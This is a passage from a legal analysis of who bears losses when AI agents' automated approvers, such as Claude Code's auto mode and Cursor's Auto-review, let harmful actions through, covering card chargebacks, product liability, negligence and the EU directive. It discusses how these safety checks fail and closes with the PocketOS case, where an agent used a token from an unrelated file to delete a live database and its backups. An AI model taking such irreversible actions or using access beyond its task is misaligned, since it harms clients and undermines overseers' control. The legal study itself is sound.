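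The mandate is evidence, but who pays still depends on the card networks' dispute rules. Under the ordinary Visa and Mastercard rules, an issuer that accepts a claim of fraud on an online purchase can usually take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. If the merchant used the network's authentication service, the issuer generally bears the loss instead. If the charge was authorised and the merchant delivered what it sold, the loss usually stays with the cardholder. The travel seller could therefore lose $1,500 in a chargeback over an agent it had never heard of. Given that risk, Chargeflow sensibly advises merchants to keep a signed consent record for every agent order.

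Under all of these rules, the vendor of the software that approved the purchase pays nothing unless it is also the merchant or the payment provider. On the panel that PYMNTS covered in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private network rules that would bind developers as well as banks and merchants. Card issuers could also volunteer to cover the loss. State of AI, an anonymous website, reports that American Express launched a scheme called Agent Purchase Protection in April.

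EU law already holds payment initiation services, which start transfers from a user's account at another bank, responsible for their part in a payment. If the user disputes the payment, the bank refunds them first, and if the service was responsible, it must compensate the bank. The service also has to prove that its part of the process worked. An agent that types card details into a shop's website would not normally count as such a service, but its vendor is in a similar position between the user and the bank.

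These protections depend on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may use new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack chargebacks and may fall outside Regulation E. An approver that checks only whether a purchase matches the user's request could miss that the user is giving up the right to a refund.

### What carries over to other harms

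Payment law protects users partly because they can't see inside the bank's systems. The same reasoning applies to the lost database. The vendor wrote the fixed part of the approver's policy and in many sessions runs the review on its servers, so it is often best placed to explain why the approver allowed the deletion. A court or legislature could require the vendor to prove that the user had authorised the action. If it followed the European rule on card records, the approver's "allow" would not be enough proof by itself.

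A cap on the user's loss could carry over too, with an exception for gross negligence. A developer who gave an agent full control of a live database with no backup might lose that protection. Reporting deadlines would make sense where a quick warning could limit the damage.

Regulation E's exception for shared cards would be a poor rule to copy for AI agents. Almost everyone who uses an agent has given it some means of access, so the exception would remove protection from the people who need it.

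The biggest difference is that a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment or recover it from the merchant, while deleted data may be gone for good. The amount of a disputed payment is also known from the start, but the loss from deleted data can be far larger than anything the user paid for the software. The client in the database case lost $200,000 and had no agreement with the vendor. Card networks also charge merchants a fee on each payment, which helps to fund refunds. If the law capped the developer's share at $50, the vendor or the client would have to cover the other $199,950 without any such fund.

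## When is an automated approver a defective product?

The client that lost $200,000 has no contract with the vendor and never saw a notice about auto mode. Product liability law can let people in that position sue the maker of a defective product even if they never bought it. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

Claimants do have to prove a defect, and one bad decision by an approver doesn't prove one. An airbag can fail to prevent an injury without being badly designed. US and EU law test for defects differently, but both exclude many of the losses agents are likely to cause.

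### Is an approver a product?

Strict product liability in the US covers products but not services. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible property sold for use or consumption, and includes other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in much the same way. An automated approver is hard to classify because downloading Claude Code looks like buying a tool, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review, which looks more like a service.

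Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In 2002 a federal judge in Connecticut rejected a mother's product liability claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her teenage son died by suicide following months of conversations with AI characters on the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

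Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as extending to AI the feature-by-feature approach that a federal court in California took to social media platforms in 2023. Other courts have been less willing. A California state judge ruled the same year that Facebook was more like a service, but did not rule on its recommendation algorithms. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says early wins like *Garcia* may give plaintiffs false hope. Ryan Calo, another law professor, predicts in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's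 *AI as a Product*.

A claim about an approver avoids the hardest problem in *Garcia* because the harm comes from the command that the program runs after the approver returns "allow", not from a person reading that word. The complaint is therefore about a function that failed, as with a faulty valve. The vendor's better argument is that it provides a service, but it supplies the same approver to everyone, and none of its employees exercises judgement for a particular customer. A court that followed *Garcia* would probably treat the approver as a product.

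### Two tests for a defective design

A claimant would usually have to argue that the approver's design is defective. A product can also be defective because of an error in manufacturing a single item, but this is rare in software because every user of a given version gets the same program. US courts have two main tests for defective design.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test works best for simple failures that people can judge without an engineer's help, such as a new ladder collapsing under a person of normal weight. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that juries should not use it for technical questions that everyday experience can't answer.

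It is hard to say what ordinary users expect of an approver. A developer who has answered prompts for a year expects Claude Code to ask before it deletes anything important. A newcomer may assume that a safety check switched on by default will catch obvious disasters. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety, which lowers the expectations of anyone who reads it. A claimant in Florida would still rely mainly on the consumer-expectations test, because the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed it in 2015 and refused to require proof of a safer design.

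Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, one that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost without ruining the product. California instead requires the manufacturer to justify the design once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. Despite the label "strict liability", the risk-utility test is close to negligence because the court judges whether the manufacturer made a sensible choice.

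Courts also have to decide what counts as a defect in an AI product, and UIC Law Library notes a debate over whether to define it by average performance, inherent risk or the user's control. Judging by average performance favours the vendor, whose approver stopped dangerous commands far more often than human testers did. But a good average can hide a weakness that would be cheap to fix. A car with an excellent safety record is still defective if its fuel tank tends to explode in rear-end collisions and a cheap shield would prevent it. An approver might have a similar defect if it tends to treat a vague request as permission to delete.

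### Safer than what?

Vendors compare the approver with manual prompts, and the approver performs much better in the published figures. A claimant can accept those figures and still win, because the alternative design can be the same approver with an added safeguard rather than a return to manual prompts.

One option is to require human confirmation for irreversible actions. Auto mode would work as it does now but stop before deleting a database or making a non-refundable purchase. Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that this is impractical, because Claude Code already prompts the user in auto mode when an action matches one of the user's "ask" rules. The company could ship such rules for a short list of destructive commands.

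The vendor would reply that software can't always tell which actions are irreversible, and that users would click through these prompts too. But Anthropic found that its own classifier had usually recognised the danger in the actions it wrongly let through, so sending those cases to the user would not require better detection.

The point about inattentive users is stronger, since the testers had approved nearly every dangerous command that the approver missed. But they were working through a stream of routine prompts with nothing of their own at stake. A developer would be much more likely to notice the danger if prompts were rare and this one named the client's live database and showed that customers had placed orders in it that morning. Anthropic's study did not test prompts like that.

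Confirmation also takes time. If Claude Code asked a person about every action the classifier's fast first stage flags, it would interrupt about 8.5% of ordinary actions. A developer whose agent sends 200 actions a day for review would answer about 17 prompts a day, which might bring back some of the fatigue. Limiting confirmation to destructive actions should reduce the number considerably.

Another option is tighter sandboxing, which would limit what the agent can reach. It works well when the task needs only a project folder. It would not have protected the client's database, because the developer wanted the agent to delete databases on that server, so the agent needed access to it. The vendor could instead make the user list the databases that the agent may change. Yang and colleagues found that stating such limits removed most of the approvers' errors. Auto mode currently does nearly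 the opposite, by nudging the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions.

The agent could copy a database before deleting it and keep the copy for, say, a week, so that a mistaken deletion could be undone even if nobody was paying attention when it happened. Suppose one in 5,000 deletions is a mistake that costs $200,000 (these numbers are invented), which makes the average loss $40 per deletion. If copying a small test database costs ten cents and takes a minute, a court would have little trouble finding this alternative reasonable.

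The calculation is different for a database of many terabytes, and a delay can't recall a leaked password or a sent message. The agent would also need enough storage and access on the client's server to make the copy, because the vendor doesn't run that server. Still, this is the client's best alternative design, because the client wouldn't have to prove that the developer would have read a prompt.

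If the vendor adds such a safeguard after the loss, US federal courts generally won't accept the change as proof that the old design was defective. The claimant can use it to show that the safeguard was feasible, but only if the vendor disputes that.

### The default as part of the design

A default is also a design choice, because it determines how the product behaves for everyone who never opens the settings. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A reversing bus had hit a school bus driver in her employer's yard. The manufacturer offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra, and the employer had decided not to buy it.

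The court ruled against the driver. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving a safety feature optional if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks.

Manual mode is now a similarly optional feature of Claude Code. An administrator who has read the documentation and kept auto mode on resembles the bus company. A freelancer who saw one line of text may not know enough to weigh the risks, and someone planning a holiday in a Claude app probably doesn't.

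But a reversing alarm makes a bus safer, while Manual mode seems to make the average user less safe. A claimant who argued that Manual should have been the default would have to show it was the better design for users in general, and Anthropic's test results would make that very difficult. It would be easier to argue that the default should have included a confirmation step or a recoverable delay, which users could switch off. The vendor knows that most people keep the default settings, so a safeguard they must find and switch on will protect few of them.

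### Why a warning may not be enough

A manufacturer must also warn users about dangers it knows or should know about, unless they are obvious. A product can be defective because its warning is missing, vague or hard to find, even if the design is sound. Anthropic warns about auto mode and advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. But terminal users see the safety warning only if they follow a link in a notice that appears once.

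A claimant must also show that a better warning would have prevented the harm. The judge in *Garcia* noted that a Florida claim for failure to warn cannot succeed if the user never read the product's warning label or already knew about the danger. Some courts elsewhere make an exception if the claimant argues that the warning was too easy to miss.

Anthropic's advice is also hard to follow. Auto mode doesn't ask the user to approve commands, so the user has to predict which tasks will involve a high-stakes change and either leave auto mode or write an "ask" rule beforehand. The freelance developer thought the job involved only test data, so the advice would not have seemed relevant. The agent also mistook a live database for a test one, which is the kind of mistake a safety check is supposed to catch.

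Even a clear warning doesn't excuse a hazard that the manufacturer could reasonably have designed out. The 1998 Restatement requires the safer design if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent warning label on the tyre, and the tyre exploded. The manufacturer was still liable because it could have given the tyre a stronger edge, as its competitors did.

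The same reasoning would help a claimant who can show that copying a database before deletion is cheap and reliable. If no available design would have removed much of the risk, the law may require only a good warning.

### The rule on pure economic loss

A claimant who proves a defect may still recover nothing, because tort law often doesn't cover pure economic loss. Tort law compensates people for harm outside a contract, and pure economic loss is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property other than the defective product.

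The US Supreme Court applied this rule to defective products in *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Faulty ship turbines had damaged only themselves, so the companies that had chartered the ships could not recover repair costs or lost income in tort. The court reasoned that commercial buyers can protect themselves against a disappointing product by negotiating a warranty.

Courts also apply the rule to people who had no chance to negotiate. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes. The leak had not damaged the businesses' property. The judges saw no clear way to limit liability for such losses, since one accident can reduce the income of many firms.

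The consumer with the unwanted $1,500 trip therefore has no product liability claim, because they lost only money.

A claim over deleted data depends largely on whether the court treats data as property. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying Missouri law rejected a pharmacy's negligence claim over records lost when its computer system failed. The court considered this the kind of loss a contract should cover. In 2007 New York's highest court ruled that someone can sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records just as they could over paper ones. That case concerned a different tort, so it supports the client only indirectly.

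If the client's order records count as property, a court can award the cost of rebuilding them and usually the profits lost as a result. Otherwise the whole $200,000 is pure economic loss. If the same records had been on paper and a defective heater had burned them, they would have counted as property.

### The EU's new directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, even if they supply the software free of charge in the course of business. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

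The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software.

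Auto mode and Auto-review both came out before the new date, so early cases may depend on which directive applies. An update makes an old product count as new only if it modifies the product substantially. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also add to or change the hazard. Someone who first installs an agent after 8 December probably has a better argument for the new rules than someone who has used it since the summer. It is unclear how courts will apply these dates to software that changes every few days.

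Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but courts must consider what the public at large can expect, given the needs of the intended users. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Courts must also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including when their concentration lapses, which should cover users who miss a one-line notice.

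If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to do so. The directive's example is a smoke alarm. A vendor could argue that an approver is different because its main purpose is to save users from interruptions. That argument would be harder for Anthropic to sustain, because it defended its new default largely on safety grounds.

Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe under the directive either. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, whether that is a competitor's approver that misses fewer harmful actions or an improved version of the same approver released a month later.

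### Updates and evidence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or a related online service still under the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates. The defence also fails if the manufacturer did not supply an update that the product needed to stay safe. A vendor that made an agent unsafe by switching on an approver through an update could not defend itself by showing that the version the user originally installed was safe.

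A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to use this defence for the errors they have measured, because they have published their approvers' miss rates.

Claimants in many European countries have had little access to the other side's documents. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can get a court order for relevant evidence, as long as the request is proportionate and the court protects trade secrets. In a case about an approver, the evidence could include the log of its decision, the policy in force at the time and the vendor's test results. If the vendor doesn't hand over what the court orders, the court must presume that the product was defective.

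Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A claimant might argue that an agent malfunctions just as obviously when it is asked to delete test databases and deletes a live one. The vendor would reply that the approver was working normally and made an error of a known kind.

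A separate presumption for complex cases may be more useful. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its link to the damage only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. The directive mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

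Vendors can't exclude this liability in their terms. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party's mistake contributed to the damage.

### Whom the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover pure economic loss, so the consumer could not use it to recover the $1,500. It also excludes data leaks, which fall under data protection law.

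The directive also excludes property used only for work. The exclusion for data is wider, because it covers data used even partly for work. Suppose a photographer keeps family pictures and clients' pictures on one laptop. If a defective charger destroyed the laptop, the photographer could claim for it as mixed-use property. If an agent wiped the drive, they could claim only for the family pictures, and probably not for any that also appeared in their professional portfolio.

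The directive is most useful for private losses. If a parent asks an agent to free up disk space and the approver lets it erase ten years of family photos, the parent could claim the cost of recovering them. As Januschewsky notes, claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. But if the parent can restore the photos from a backup at no cost, there may be no financial loss to compensate. Whether the parent can claim for distress depends on national law.

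### National laws are late

Each of the 27 member states must pass its own law to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts and seven had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

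Germany has since adopted the new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October. In Austria, a ministry had written a draft, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there can't sue a vendor under the directive, because directives don't directly impose duties on private companies. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. The claimant may be able to sue the state for failing to implement it.

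The national laws will differ in ways that matter for AI. Finland's draft doesn't let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany and most of the other countries compared in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) keep that defence. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumption about excessive difficulties. This could help people who sue over an approver, but it might conflict with the directive, which generally prohibits member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

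### The deleted database under both systems

In the US the client would sue the vendor as a bystander. Florida and many other states allow strict liability claims by foreseeable bystanders, and a vendor can easily foresee that its agent will work on other people's servers.

The approver never saw the list of databases, so it had little basis for judging whether the agent had picked a test one. Anthropic withholds such results to keep out planted instructions, and a court might well accept that reason. The client would do better to argue that a vendor whose approver works without this information should have made the deletion recoverable. The vendor could respond that whoever ran the server should have kept a backup. That might reduce the client's compensation, but it would not show that the agent's design was safe.

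The rule on pure economic loss would probably be the client's biggest obstacle. The client is better placed than the pharmacy in the Missouri case, which had bought the system that failed and could have negotiated its terms. The client never dealt with the vendor, and its database was not part of the vendor's product. But the client had a contract with the developer, and a court could decide that it should seek its money under that contract. The client could recover the full $200,000 from the vendor, but probably would not.

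In the EU, a client that is a company has no claim under the directive. A sole trader is a natural person, but the claim still fails because a shop's order records are professional data. In either case, the client also cannot use the directive's presumptions or disclosure rules. It could sue the developer for breach of contract, or sue the vendor under ordinary national law, where it would usually have to prove fault.

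## How would a court divide fault among vendor, deployer and user?

Businesses as well as consumers can sue for negligence, so it is the client's main alternative to a product liability claim. In the US, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. If several parties were careless, the court divides the loss among them. Juries take these steps in ordinary car accident cases. With an automated approver, causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove.

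### Did the vendor take over the user's job?

A company owes reasonable care to people whom its conduct puts at risk of physical harm. A vendor whose agent can delete databases will struggle to deny that duty, but it could argue that the user created the danger by setting the task and supplying the login. Claimants can also rely on the doctrine of negligent undertaking, under which someone who takes on a protective task must do it with care, even if they had no obligation to take it on.

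In *Florence v Goldberg* (1978), a mother stopped walking her six-year-old to school after seeing that the police always posted a guard at the crossing. One day the guard was ill, the police sent no replacement, and a car hit the child. New York's highest court held the city liable because parents had come to rely on the guards, even though the city did not have to provide them in the first place.

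Section 323 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) states the general rule that anyone who provides a service, paid or free, must take reasonable care if they should recognise that the service is necessary to protect another person or that person's belongings. If they don't, they are liable for the resulting physical harm, provided that their carelessness increased the risk or the other person was relying on them.

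The approver fits this description fairly well. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, it acknowledged that asking for approval keeps users safe, and the approver now provides much of that protection. A user who stops reading commands because a program checks them is in a similar position to the mother.

Anthropic would reply that it never took over all of the reviewing, since it tells users in its documentation that auto mode does not replace review of sensitive operations. It would also argue that the approver lowered the risk for most people, but that is a weak answer to someone who used to read every command.

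Section 324A extends the rule to outsiders such as the freelancer's client. The vendor is liable to them if its carelessness increased their risk, if they or the user relied on the service, or if the vendor had taken over a duty that the user owed them. The freelancer owed the client reasonable care with its data, which includes checking a deletion before it runs. But many courts hold that a defendant has taken over a duty only if it entirely replaced the other person's efforts. An insurer that inspects a factory once a year doesn't replace the owner's precautions. Auto mode comes closer to replacing the user's efforts, because it removes the prompts and leaves users to switch them back on.

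Both sections cover only physical harm, including property damage, so the consumer with the unwanted trip has no claim. The client again needs a court to treat its deleted records as property, because the rule on pure economic loss also limits negligence claims. If the court does, it would probably find a duty, since damage to other people's data is an obvious risk of an agent that works on their servers.

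### Was the vendor careless?

In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. In that case, a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man employed to look after it was ashore. The court concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone on board during working hours, so it could not recover its full loss.

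A vendor that stops asking the user to confirm an agent's actions also removes a person who was checking them. Suppose one in 10,000 of the deletions the approval software allows is a mistake, and the average mistake costs $20,000 (all numbers here are invented). The expected loss is $2 per deletion. A mandatory confirmation takes the user 20 seconds, which costs 50 cents at $90 an hour. Because the confirmation costs less than the expected loss, the vendor looks careless for not requiring it.

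But a confirmation prevents only the mistakes that users notice. If they notice 5%, each prompt saves 10 cents and costs 50. Users would have to notice a quarter of the mistakes for the prompts to be worth their cost.

The result changes if the vendor requires confirmation only for deletions of valuable data. Suppose one deletion in twenty affects data that existed before the session, and those deletions account for 90% of the expected loss. Each then carries an expected loss of $36, so even a 5% catch rate saves $1.80, while the interruption costs 50 cents. A vendor could be careless for not requiring confirmation of these deletions, even though requiring it for every deletion would be wasteful.

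Claimants usually have to estimate the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L) from outside. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that an AI system's own risk assessments can supply both. A vendor that measures its approver's misses and logs its verdicts already has many of these numbers.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

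A claimant would do better to criticise a lack of clear limits on what the agent could touch than the choice of reviewing model, because Yang and colleagues found that a stronger reviewing model helped much less than such limits. A claimant could still argue that a careful company would pay for a better model. For example, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, discloses in *Run Modes* that its approver, Auto-review, runs on small models and "can make mistakes".

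A court might infer carelessness from the accident itself. Axios quotes law professor Anat Lior as saying that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the underlying data. An agent that deletes a live database when asked to delete test ones seems like a similar case. But the inference makes sense only for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, and judging by the published miss rates, even a carefully built approver will probably make such mistakes regularly.

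In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. When an agent does harm and nobody was careless, negligence law leaves the loss with the victim.

### Would a prompt have prevented the harm?

In the basic legal sense, a breach causes harm if the harm would not have happened without the breach. The claimant must show that this is more likely than not, so a 40% chance is not enough. A claimant who argues that the vendor should have kept manual prompts must therefore show that the user would probably have refused this command.

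Anthropic's study with paid testers weakens the argument that manual prompts would have prevented the harm. Its approver allowed 116 dangerous commands, of which testers had refused only six, or 5.2%. At that rate, manual prompts would have failed to stop about 95% of the dangerous commands that the approver allowed. The testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6% overstates how much manual prompts would have helped in these cases. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the approver blocked but far fewer of those it missed, which suggests that people and the approver tend to overlook the same commands.

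Six is a small count, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% is far below half.

The claimant's best reply is that they were more careful than the average tester. They were looking after a real client's data and may have refused suspicious commands before. To win on this point, they would need to be roughly ten times as likely as the testers to refuse. That is a large difference, but people can be that careful, since the best-informed group in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped about three-quarters of unsafe requests. A record of the claimant's past refusals, especially of deletions, would be the most persuasive evidence.

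If the claimant is the client, the court has to ask how carefully the developer read prompts, which the client may know nothing about. The average may also overstate how carefully some developers checked commands. Nearly half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. If such a rule covered the harmful command, Manual mode would not have shown a prompt.

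Courts are wary of using statistics about other cases to decide what happened in a particular one. In 1945 Massachusetts's highest court rejected a claim against a bus company when almost the only evidence was that no other company was licensed to run buses on the street where the accident happened. So a vendor can't treat the 5% as conclusive. But the claimant has the burden of proof, so even a court that ignored the statistics would need some other reason to believe that the user would have said no.

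Courts occasionally make the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The state's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A claimant could make the same argument against a vendor that removed the person watching the agent, since that person would also have been a witness. The comparison is imperfect because no law requires permission prompts, and Anthropic could offer its study to meet the burden.

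Some states let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival, even if the chance was below 50%. If a court applied this approach to the client's $200,000, a 5.2% chance would be worth about $10,000. Courts have mostly limited the approach to medical cases.

Claimants will usually do better to name a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user, such as a copy made before each deletion, because causation is then straightforward to prove. They could instead argue that the approver should have blocked the command, which would certainly have prevented the deletion, but they would then have to prove that a careful vendor's approver would have caught it.

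### Turning fault into percentages

If more than one party was careless, a jury assigns each a percentage of the fault. It considers how risky each party's conduct was, what they knew, and how strongly the conduct contributed to the harm. A careless claimant recovers less or nothing, depending on the state. In California and several other states, a claimant who was 70% to blame still recovers 30% of the loss. Most states give nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame, and a few, including Maryland and Virginia, give nothing to one who was even slightly at fault.

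States also differ on what happens when a defendant can't pay. In some, each defendant owes only its own percentage. In others, the claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. California follows the second rule for financial losses, which makes a wealthy vendor worth suing even if its share of the fault is only 10%.

An employer must pay for harm that its staff carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. If the developer had worked for a web agency, the agency would have had to pay the developer's share. A client generally doesn't have to pay for a freelancer's mistakes, because a freelancer is an independent contractor. The rule doesn't cover an agent or an approver either, because software isn't an employee. The claimant has to find a careless person or company behind the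 software.

The user's share of the fault depends largely on what access they gave the agent. If the job involved a few test files and a narrower login would have taken five minutes to set up, it is hard to excuse giving the agent a login that can delete everything on the server. If the deployer issued that login, the deployer would bear some or all of that blame instead.

Loosened rules count against the user only if they let the harmful action through. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, though Anthropic describes this as a best effort and admits that its list will always be incomplete. A user who deliberately turns off every check has a much weaker position, while one who never changed a default has made no comparable choice. Cursor's Run Everything mode turns off every check, and a copy of Cursor's June documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026) recommends it only if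 "you accept the risk and want zero prompts".

Ignoring a warning also raises the user's share of fault, but how much depends on the warning. Dismissing a message that names the live database is reckless, whereas most people don't follow links to documentation.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has prevented vendors, deployers and users from blaming the agent. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

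Defendants would otherwise base the argument on the law of intervening causes, under which an independent event can break the link between a careless act and the harm. A California Legislature analysis of the bill anticipated that they would use an AI system's independence in this way.

Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate because the law creates no new liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of other people and companies, as Senate amendments in September 2025 made clear.

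Under AB 316, Anthropic could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the live database on its own. It could still argue that a prompt would not have helped, or that the developer's login gave too much access. The same restriction applies to the freelancer, because the law also covers people who only use AI.

A vendor barred from arguing that the AI acted alone may make nearly the same argument by claiming that nobody could have predicted the particular chain of errors. Courts can reject this argument by asking whether the general type of accident was foreseeable. A vendor that has published its approver's miss rate would have difficulty arguing that a wrongful approval was unforeseeable.

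### Finding fault in the log

Yao accepts that this broad view of foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't divide the blame. He instead classifies each harmful step by how it relates to the user's plan. In pure tool use, the user controls every step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In joint planning, either the user sets a goal and the agent works out how to achieve it, or the agent gives advice and the user carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim the user never gave it.

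A court would use the log to classify the harmful step. It would check whether the user set a goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as irreversibility, without confirmation. If the chain exists, the case is one of joint planning, even if the user never authorised the harmful step.

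Yao applies the law on independent contractors to joint planning in which the agent chooses the method. Someone who hires a contractor and lets them choose the method is generally not liable if the method is careless. Yao would therefore hold the developer or deployer responsible for failing to restrict what the agent could do. For drift, he borrows the rule that an employer isn't liable when a worker abandons the job for private purposes, and proposes strict liability for the developer.

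The contractor comparison is a reason for the user to pay less, but not for the vendor to pay more. When a human contractor is careless, the contractor pays, and the company that made the contractor's tools normally doesn't. A claimant would still have to show that the vendor was careless or that its product was defective.

Yao also proposes that agents should obtain confirmation before every high-risk action. This raises the causation problem again, since people may approve the action anyway, and Yao acknowledges that they may get used to such prompts. He argues more persuasively that choosing an autonomous mode can increase a user's share of the blame if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. A default that the user never chose would rarely meet that test.

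Yao's framework depends on good logs. In a case about an approver, a useful log would contain the user's instructions, the results the agent had received, the command, the approver's verdict and reasons, and who chose the mode. The vendor or deployer often controls this evidence, which may show that it was at fault. Yao would let courts draw an adverse inference from missing or selective logs, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging.

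Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an AI system's design and behaviour for signs of human fault, an approach they call Operational Agency. The system's goals would serve as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took.

The court then draws a diagram in which arrows connect the people, companies and AI systems involved. Each arrow has a weight, such as heavy or light, based on how much that influence matters for blame. In one example, an agent infringes copyright after a user innocently asks for a market report. The user's arrow is light, and the developer's is heavy if its own tests had revealed the problem. The user's arrow becomes heavy if they told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. AI systems can't be liable, so all the blame falls on people and companies.

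An approver is well suited to this analysis because it is built to predict harm, and any ratings in its log show which risks it identified. But this could reward vendors for recording less, since an approver that logs only "allow" leaves much less evidence than one that gives reasons. Yao's rule on missing logs would reduce that incentive.

The weights also look more precise than they are. Two experts could draw the same diagram and disagree about which arrows deserve heavy weights, and Mukherjee and Chang leave that decision to the judge or jury. They concede that their framework does not address factual causation, so it can't help a claimant whose case depends on a missing prompt.

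### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which contained the live database and its backups.

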